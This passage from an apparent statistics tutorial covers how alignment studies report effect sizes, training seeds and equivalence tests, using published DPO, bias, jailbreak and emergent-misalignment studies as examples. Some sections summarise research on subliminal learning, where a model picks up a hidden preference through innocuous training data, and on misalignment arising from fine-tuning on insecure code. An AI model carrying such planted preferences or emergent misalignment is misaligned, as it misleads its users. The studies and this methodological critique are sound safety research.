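$$d_z = \frac{\bar d}{s_{\text{diff}}} = \frac{t}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t$ is the paired t-statistic and $n$ the number of items.

The correlation $r$ between the two methods' scores connects the formulas. If both methods have the same spread $s$, the variance of the paired differences is $2s^2(1-r)$, so

$$d_z = \frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{2(1-r)}} = \frac{d_s}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}.$$

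| Correlation between methods | Paired d for a pooled d of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 1.58 |
| 0.99 | 3.54 |

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) gives an example from psychology with invented data. An effect of 17 milliseconds has a pooled d of about 0.31, because the standard deviations in the two conditions are 52 and 57 milliseconds. The differences have a standard deviation of only 17.7, so the paired d is 0.96. These figures imply a correlation of 0.95 between the conditions. The logits of two models fine-tuned from the same base model could easily correlate this strongly, because if the base model strongly favours one answer to an item, the fine-tuned models will often favour it too.

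Each formula has its uses. Lakens explains that software for planning paired studies takes the paired d as its input. The pooled d suits comparisons between studies, since it does not depend on whether the design was paired. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a study of word and colour associations, therefore reports a paired d beside one based on the average spread of the two conditions. A paper that gives only "Cohen's d" leaves the reader to work out which formula it used. (Some papers divide by the spread across training seeds, which gives yet another d.)

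Shi's Cohen's d values are paired, meaning that each is the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts (for example, 2.025/1.967 = 1.03). If the items' logits had a standard deviation of 4, the same mean shift would give a pooled d of about 0.5.

### Why Cohen's labels do not carry over

Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), a study of why language models give wrong answers they could have avoided, repeats these labels in its statistical appendix and adds "very large" above 1.5. Lakens calls the values arbitrary and recommends them only for findings so new that nothing comparable exists. An intervention that reliably reduces suicides can have a d of 0.1 and still be important.

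Benchmarks add a further difficulty, because the people who write the items also determine the standard deviation. Suppose a method raises the logit of a harmful answer by 2 on average, and the rise varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.5. A researcher could measure it on a set of similar prompts or on a mixture of blatant and borderline ones:

| Items | Spread of logits across items | Pooled d | Paired d |
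|---|---|---|---|
| Similar prompts | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Mixed prompts | 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The pooled d falls from "very large" to "medium" even though the method has the same effect on each kind of prompt. The paired d stays the same here, but it measures how uniform the change is. A method that raised logits by an average of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, would also have a paired d of 4.

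Cohen's d also depends on how many sampled answers are averaged per item. In Miller's case of evenly spread difficulty, scores from single answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a rise of 10 percentage points gives a pooled d of about 0.20. Averaging many answers per item lowers the standard deviation to 0.29 and raises d to about 0.35, although the models have not changed.

On small benchmarks, d is also imprecise. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which tests whether language models can control their own internal representations, gives a standard error for the pooled d:

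$$SE_d = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0}{n_1n_0}+\frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_0)}}.$$

With 50 separate items for each method and a d of 0.5, the standard error is 0.20 and the 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.90, which includes Cohen's values for small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8) effects. Brysbaert points out that a paired study with 20 participants is significant only if the observed d exceeds 0.47. The same threshold applies when two methods are compared on the same 20 items, so if the true effect is smaller than 0.47, a significant result overstates it.

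### Four published effect sizes

The four studies below did not use token logits, but each shows a problem that also affects d or log-odds on logit scores.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, had six language models describe the personality of a candidate they had supposedly just hired, given only the candidate's sex. The models rated 100 statements. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 1 to 5 and repeated the exercise 400 times for each sex and language. Claude Opus 4.5, prompted in Korean, rated women as more emotional than men with a d of 2.04. The figure for Korean people describing themselves is 0.41, and the paper presents Claude's difference as five times as large.

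Claude's gap is 0.41 points on the five-point scale, and its d is large because the standard deviation is only 0.20. That standard deviation measures how one model's ratings vary over repeated runs, whereas the human one measures how people differ from each other. If the Korean respondents had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, their gap would be about 0.25 points, and Claude's would be 1.7 times as large instead of five times. Choi and colleagues warn that the two kinds of measurement are not equivalent, but reporting a ratio of five could lead readers to treat them as if they were.

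Averaging items raises d further, because it removes much of the random variation while the mean gap per item stays at 0.41 points. The emotionality score is the mean of 16 items, whose separate values of d run from 0.44 to 1.03. Averages of four items have values between 1.00 and 1.44, and the average of all 16 reaches 2.04. One of the paper's robustness checks seems to show the same effect unintentionally. For the four fearfulness items, which have a gap of 0.50 points, it gives a d of 1.44 by one formula and 0.81 by another. With 400 runs per sex and similar spreads, the two formulas should nearly agree. The lower value is consistent with a standard deviation taken from single ratings.

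The comparison between models is better supported. Choi and colleagues also report raw differences, and by that measure the gap is still about four times as large for the three models built mainly for English as for the three built for East Asian languages, compared with 5.4 times in units of d. A small spread also does not produce a large d by itself. DeepSeek's model, prompted in English, had a spread of 0.195 and a d of only 0.18.

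Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, report a d of 10.98. They asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight worked examples in the prompt. With two examples, the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.525 to 0.866. They attribute the extreme d to near-zero variance without examples, where the model fails very consistently, and advise against taking the number literally.

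The paper's explanation is probably wrong. A model that gets about half of the articles right has nearly the largest possible variance for pass/fail scores, and the paper's confidence interval is wider with no examples than with two. If F1 is close to the share of articles sorted correctly, the item-level d is about 0.8. For two other models, the paper reports d values of 1.70 and 2.14, with p-values of 0.23 and 0.12. These effect sizes and p-values cannot both describe 200 separate items, because a pooled d of 1.70 with 200 items per condition would give a t-statistic of 17.

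All three values are within about 10% of the change in F1 divided by a standard error estimated from the bootstrap intervals, so they were probably calculated that way. A standard error shrinks as the number of items grows, so a "d" calculated this way would roughly double on 800 articles without any change in the models. The 0.34 rise in F1 is striking in itself and doesn't need to be standardised.

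In *Bioalignment* (2026), Northen and Wang studied whether fine-tuning on biology papers makes models more favourable to biological solutions to engineering problems. Each of 50 prompts lists three biological and three synthetic approaches, and the model states a probability of success for each. The score is the average probability for the biological approaches minus the average for the synthetic ones. They tested the change in score with a paired t-test but reported a pooled d, and called the effect large for a Llama model and medium for a Qwen model.

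| Model | Change in score | Pooled d, as reported | Paired d, from t | Divided by the untuned model's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 13.2 points | 0.87 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| Qwen 3B | 5.4 points | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Dividing the t-statistics, 4.23 and 2.89, by $\sqrt{50}$ gives the paired values, which are medium and small by Cohen's labels. The right-hand column gives Glass's Δ, which Lakens recommends when the two standard deviations differ substantially. The reported figures imply that Llama's scores varied considerably more from prompt to prompt after fine-tuning.

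The ratio of the pooled to the paired d also implies a correlation close to zero between the scores before and after fine-tuning, so the paired test had almost no advantage over an unpaired one. Random variation in the models' written estimates could explain the low correlation. The changes in points are easier to interpret than any of the three standardised versions. Llama's score rose by 13 points (interval about 7 to 19) and Qwen's by 5 points (interval about 2 to 9). Northen and Wang caution that nobody knows how these stated probabilities relate to what the models would decide.

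van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, used log-odds ratios instead of d. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a preference from a "teacher" model through training data that never mention it, such as lists of numbers. The researchers told a teacher that it loved Donald Trump, trained a student on number sequences from that teacher, and asked the student about its favourite politician. The student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on neutral numbers. The log-odds ratio is about 8.6.

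The behaviour did change greatly here, but the log-odds ratio alone would not show that, because a rise from one in a million to about 0.5% has the same ratio. van der Weijden and colleagues warn that the measure depends heavily on the base rate, and they give both percentages. The ratio also depends on very few answers. At a rate of 0.06%, 5,000 answers contain about three mentions of Trump. One mention would have given a log-odds ratio of 9.8 and six would have given 8.0, while the difference between the rates would have stayed at 78 percentage points. With no mentions, the ratio would have been infinite.

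### Reporting on the probability scale

The table applies several measures of effect size to two changes discussed above.

| Measure | 0.1% to 1% | 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logits | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Odds ratio | 10.1 | 2.25 |
| Cohen's h | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Change in percentage points | 0.9 | 20 |
| Additional cases per million answers | 9,000 | 200,000 |

Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions. *In-Context Neurofeedback* uses it for the models' reports about themselves and keeps d for continuous scores. The formula for h is $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_0}$, and its standard error, $\sqrt{1/n_1+1/n_0}$, depends only on the numbers of observations. Because h doesn't use a standard deviation across items, a change in their spread cannot inflate it. But few readers know what an h of 0.14 means, and percentage points are clearer.

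For most comparisons of alignment methods, the main result should be the difference in average probability, with an interval. The researcher converts each item's logit into a probability for each method, subtracts one method's probability from the other's, and analyses the differences as paired scores. For rare behaviour, an odds ratio is also useful if reported with the base rate, because a sevenfold rise might look negligible as a difference of half a percentage point.

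Logits have to be converted to probabilities before they are averaged. Suppose three items have probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 50%, and a method adds one logit to each. The probabilities become 0.27%, 23% and 73%, and their average rises from 20% to 32%. Averaging the logits first and then converting gives a rise from 4.6% to 11.6%, which is the change for a single hypothetical item of average difficulty. The same applies to a logistic mixed model, where the analyst can predict every item's probability under each method, average the predictions for each method and take the difference.

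In the example where the average logit rises from −7 to −5, the average probability rises from 0.15% to 1.1%, while the typical item's probability rises from 0.09% to 0.67%. The average rises more because of a minority of susceptible items. If the logits follow a normal distribution, the most susceptible tenth of the items produces more than a third of the harmful answers. A simple interval for the average therefore depends heavily on a few items, which are worth listing when the benchmark is small.

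If there are 60 items and each shifts by 2 logits, the result could read: "Method B raised the average probability of a harmful answer from 0.15% to 1.1%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 1.2)." A researcher can also report the shift in logits, along with the standard deviation across items and the correlation between the methods, so that readers can compute either version of d.

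## Twenty variants of DPO and five seeds: the training run as the unit

"Method B raised the average probability of a harmful answer" is a claim about a method, but the previous section calculated its interval from one model per method. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters, so each model is a single sample from those its method could produce.

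### More runs or more items

Suppose a researcher trains $R$ models with one method and tests all of them on the same $n$ items. The variance of their mean score has a run part and an item part:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{s_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\tau^2}{n}.$$

Here $s_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the runs' scores, and $\tau^2$ is the variance across items of the average pass rate on each item. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) likewise uses the law of total variance to derive a separate term for variation between training runs. If two methods are tested on the same items and their runs are equally variable, the variance of the difference between them is $2s_{\text{run}}^2/R + \omega^2/n$, where $\omega^2$ is the variance across items of the difference between the methods' pass rates.

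The table gives the standard error of that difference, in percentage points, when the standard deviation between runs is 2.27 points and $\omega$ is 20 points.

| Runs per method | 1,319 items | 13,190 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With one run per method, ten times as many items make almost no difference, while four more runs cut the standard error by more than half. (More items do reduce $s_{\text{run}}$ a little, because part of it is luck on particular items, but it levels off at the true spread between the models.)

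For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks comparing training data and recipes for models that reason in Greek. Late in the project, they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 items. The standard deviation across runs is 4.4 points, whereas the choice of items contributes a standard error of about 1.7. This control invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. One accuracy effect survived, and they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

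Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their standard deviation of 4.4.

Intervals that resample only the test problems omit the variation between training runs. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) acknowledges this about its own intervals. After adding the variance between two control runs, it puts the smallest detectable effect at about 3 points. Standard deviations across seeds can omit the variation between test items instead. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, tested one model under three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points. It warns against using them to judge whether two models differ, because every repetition used the same items.

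Those three seeds controlled the testing rather than the training, and "five seeds" in a paper can refer to either. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares its new method with DPO "across five random seeds", but describes them as seeds for sampling answers. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method, states explicitly that resampling answers does not replace retraining. Its researchers lacked the resources to retrain every model, so they sampled answers to 50 prompts five times from the same trained models.

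### A hundred runs on a mathematics benchmark

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared standard DPO with 19 modifications of it. Most change the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. IPO, for example, uses a squared loss, while SimPO drops DPO's comparison with a frozen copy of the original model and adjusts for answer length. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of the 20 methods and tested each trained model on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run fine-tuning experiments only once because of the cost, so five runs per method is more than most studies have.

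Li correctly treated the training run as the unit of analysis, comparing five scores with five scores in a Welch t-test. With 19 comparisons, Bonferroni's correction requires a p-value below 0.0026. The intervals below are calculated from Li's means and standard deviations and are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Method | Mean score | SD across runs | Difference from DPO | 95% interval | p |
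|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.8 to 6.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | −0.2 to 5.4 | 0.061 |
| Hinge | 49.9% | 2.4 | +0.1 | −3.3 to 3.5 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | −14.4 to −1.8 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | −14.7 to −8.3 | < 0.0001 |

Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at the corrected threshold, and it performs worse. Li concludes that none of the variants beats standard DPO, that practitioners can safely use DPO, and that new loss functions bring negligible gains.

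The correction itself is reasonable, because if all 19 variants were as good as DPO, at least one would reach a p-value as low as ORPO's up to 23% of the time. The less strict Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg procedures would also leave SimPO as the only significant result. ORPO's lead is probably exaggerated, because it is the largest of 19.

But a lead that is not significant after correction is not necessarily negligible. ORPO's d is 2.48, so its lead is about two and a half times the typical spread between runs. An interval adjusted for 19 comparisons runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for ORPO to a large advantage. AlphaPO scored 8 points below DPO, and that difference is not significant after correction either.

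A follow-up experiment could settle the matter with five new runs each of ORPO and DPO. Because it would make only one planned comparison, it would need no multiple-testing correction, and it would detect a true 4-point lead more than 80% of the time if the spreads stayed the same. At Li's figures of about 20 minutes per DPO run and $3 per GPU-hour, training the ten models would cost roughly $10.

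### How much five runs can detect

Li states that the five-seed design has 80% power to detect effects of at least 1 point, or a d of 0.8. But with five runs per method, the power to detect a d of 0.8 is about 20% at the 5% level and about 2% at the corrected threshold. Also, the two effect sizes are equivalent only if the standard deviation across runs is 1.25 points. DPO's is 2.27, so a 1-point difference is a d of 0.44, which a t-test would detect about 10% of the time.

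With five runs per method, a comparison has 80% power only if the true d is at least about 2.0 without correction, or 3.4 with it. Given DPO's spread, those are differences of 4.6 and 7.7 points. The study could therefore be expected to detect a large failure such as SimPO's, but not the gains of a few points that papers on new methods usually report.

The approximate number of runs needed per method is

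$$R \approx \frac{15.7\,s_{\text{run}}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

for 80% power to detect a true difference $\Delta$. For a 1-point difference at DPO's spread this gives 81 runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the formula to runs with a standard deviation of 5 points and gets 16 runs for a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. It points out that researchers can also reduce the spread. In one of its cases, training with a 4-bit number format cut the standard deviation to about a third, which lowered the requirement from 56 runs to about 6.

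Comparing methods on a single run each is even worse. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues in which such comparisons showed a false improvement about one time in ten and failed to detect three out of four real ones.

With so few runs, the p-value also depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. A permutation test avoids this assumption by comparing the observed difference with the differences from every way of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five. There are 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. No variant could have met Li's threshold of 0.0026 with this test.

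*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with random rewards. It pairs runs that share a seed and tests their differences by flipping the signs. With five pairs, this test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. The study uses up to 32 seeds and notes that its 200 test questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds".

### Showing that two methods are equal

The Hinge variant scored almost exactly the same as DPO, with a p-value of 0.94. The interval includes differences of more than 3 points in either direction, so this is not strong evidence that the two methods are equally good.

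An equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that the methods differ by enough to matter. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, say 2 points. The researcher then tests two hypotheses, that the new method is worse by 2 points or more and that it is better by 2 points or more. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, the methods can be declared equivalent to within 2 points. This happens exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin, which is the rule Singh proposed for compressed models. The interval is 90% because each test puts 5% in one tail.

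Five runs per method do not show equivalence to within 2 points even for Hinge, the variant closest to DPO, because its 90% interval runs from −2.7 to +2.9 points. If scores vary between runs as much as DPO's do, a study would need about 23 runs per method to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the methods are equal.

Alderete and colleagues ran equivalence tests on this scale. They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe prompts, either by updating all its parameters or by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They did 15 runs with each approach and fixed the margin at 2 points before the first run.

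| Learning rates | Full training minus LoRA | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| set in advance | +2.06 points | 1.17 to 2.95 | inconclusive |
| chosen by the same search for both | −0.37 points | −0.75 to 0.00 | equivalent |

With learning rates set in advance, full training was clearly better than LoRA, but the data could not show whether the gap exceeded 2 points. The lead disappeared after both methods received the same amount of learning-rate tuning. The intervals are based on variation between runs, so they apply to new models tested on the same 1,709 prompts. A claim about other prompts would also have to account for variation between prompts.

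The change between the two rows is also relevant to Li's study, which used default settings for every variant instead of tuning each one. Even a hundred runs per variant would have compared them only at those settings.

### Seeds that changed nothing

After the main experiments, Li discovered that many of the runs were copies of each other. The training software uses a component called DistributedSampler to order the examples. Its seed defaults to 0, and Li's code never passed it the run's seed. The models started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order, so supposedly separate runs of SFT, DPO and its variants went through identical updates. DPO, for example, scored exactly 51.18% under three different seeds.

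Identical runs add no information about a method's variability. Three copies of one score have a standard deviation of zero, which a researcher could mistake for perfect stability. Li deserves credit for reporting the bug and recommending that others check for it, which only requires looking for identical scores or training losses under different seeds.

Li then fixed the code and trained five methods again at 1.5 billion parameters, with three genuine seeds each:

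| Method | Score before the fix | Scores after the fix | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 54.4% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 52.2% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 51.2% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 49.1% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 38.7% |

For both DPO and SimPO, the old score is higher than all three new ones. Li also reran several methods at 3 billion parameters, with one or two seeds each, but does not report repeating the 100-run comparison or the 7-billion-parameter experiments.

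Li notes that 12 of the 20 methods in the 100-run comparison had identical final losses across all five seeds, which suggests that each of the 12 produced the same model five times. The tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, so identical models should get identical scores. Yet the scores of all 20 methods varied across seeds, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 5.1 points. DPO had a mean of 49.76% and a standard deviation of 2.27 points, although it scored 51.18% every time in the other runs before the fix. Li does not explain the variation. If it came from the testing or from differences between machines, the p-values do not measure how much a new training run would change the scores.

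The reruns are therefore the better evidence, and they count against the conclusion that no variant beats DPO. All three IPO runs scored above all three DPO runs, with a mean lead of 3.2 points and a Welch interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.8. The p-value is about 0.01, which passes Bonferroni's correction for the three variants in the reruns. This result depends heavily on assuming normality, because a permutation test, which doesn't make that assumption, could not give a p-value below 0.10 with three runs per method. But IPO had also led by 2.6 points in the 100-run comparison. SimPO's deficit also appears in both sets of runs.

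Li's estimate that the choice of loss function changes scores by about 1 point seems to date from before the fix. DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of each other then, but they are 3.2 points apart in the reruns.

Li's standard deviations for these reruns are also too small, because Li divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs instead of by one less than that number. For DPO at 3 billion parameters, the two runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%, so the standard deviation is 2.8 points, not 2.0. Two runs are too few to support Li's reading of this spread as a sign that training is less stable at that size than at 1.5 billion, since the 95% interval for their standard deviation extends from 1.3 to about 90 points.

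### A ranking that changes with model size

Li reports that the ranking of methods reverses between small and large models. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first and SFT last. The paper scores answers strictly, accepting only those in the required format, but also gives lenient scores, which accept the answer anywhere in the text.

| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
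|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

The scores at 7 billion parameters are in effect single runs, since the methods with more than one seed show a standard deviation of exactly zero. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO could easily be due to chance, since SimPO's scores alone had a standard deviation of 2.2 points in the reruns at 1.5 billion. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT is much harder to attribute to chance, but it mostly reflects formatting and shrinks to 0.7 points under lenient scoring, where SimPO comes fourth of five. SFT falls from first place to last under both kinds of scoring.

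More seeds at 1.5 billion parameters could not have revealed any of this. A claim that one method is better in general covers other base models as well as other runs, so the base model is also a unit of analysis. The study's four model sizes, all from one family, are a small sample of base models.

### Seeds in safety studies

Changing only the seed for alignment training misses the variation that comes from pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models. They attributed 49% of the variance in the models' average safety scores to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the later safety training.

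In the earlier example from Fraser and colleagues, five fine-tuning runs ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 in harmfulness on SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts. That range overstates the effect of the training seed. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so part of the variation comes from sampling. The example is also the most extreme of 20 cases, which combine two base models, two data sets and five lengths of training. If sampling were the only source of variation and every prompt had the same chance of a harmful answer, a range this wide would appear somewhere among the 20 cases about one time in five. Real prompts differ in difficulty, which reduces sampling noise and makes it less likely that sampling alone explains the range.

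Fine-tuning made the models considerably more harmful in every case, so the study's main finding does not depend on the seed, but its smaller effects do. For example, the Llama models were on average more harmful at the higher temperature, but the ranges of the five runs overlapped so much that a researcher with one run might have found the opposite.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Each model completed 240 prompts three times, and another language model rated the answers from 0 to 10. They counted an effect as consistent only if it was significant under both seeds.

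Two of the 12 models met this standard, and three more showed a significant effect with only one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all 23 tests (one run was missing). This reduced the number of significant results from seven to six, but the same two models still met the standard.

Some of their results show why both seeds were needed. Positive numbers mean that insecure code made the model worse:

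| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

For Llama-3.3, one seed showed nearly significant harm and the other a significant improvement. The two estimates differ by 2.8 standard errors, more than variation in the answers can easily explain. Each p-value is computed from the answers of one pair of models, so it applies only to that pair and not to the next one the same training would produce.

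Requiring significance twice protects well against false positives but misses many real effects. If each test has 80% power, a real effect passes both only 64% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base counts as inconsistent, even though its two estimates have the same sign and are well within each other's margin of error. Averaging the effect over seeds and reporting an interval based on the spread between runs would use the data better, though with two seeds that interval would be extremely wide.

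Schreiber and Goldstein advise stopping training early, before misalignment appears. To find that point, they look for the latest saved version of the model at which the difference between secure and insecure training is not significant, and call it safe. This treats a lack of evidence for harm as evidence of safety. By the same rule, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base under seed 100 would be safe at the end of training, even though its estimated effect of 1.34 is larger than the 1.02 for Qwen3-235B, which counts as misaligned. An equivalence test would call a version safe only if the data ruled out a harmful effect larger than a margin set in advance, so noisy measurements would make the test harder to pass, not easier.
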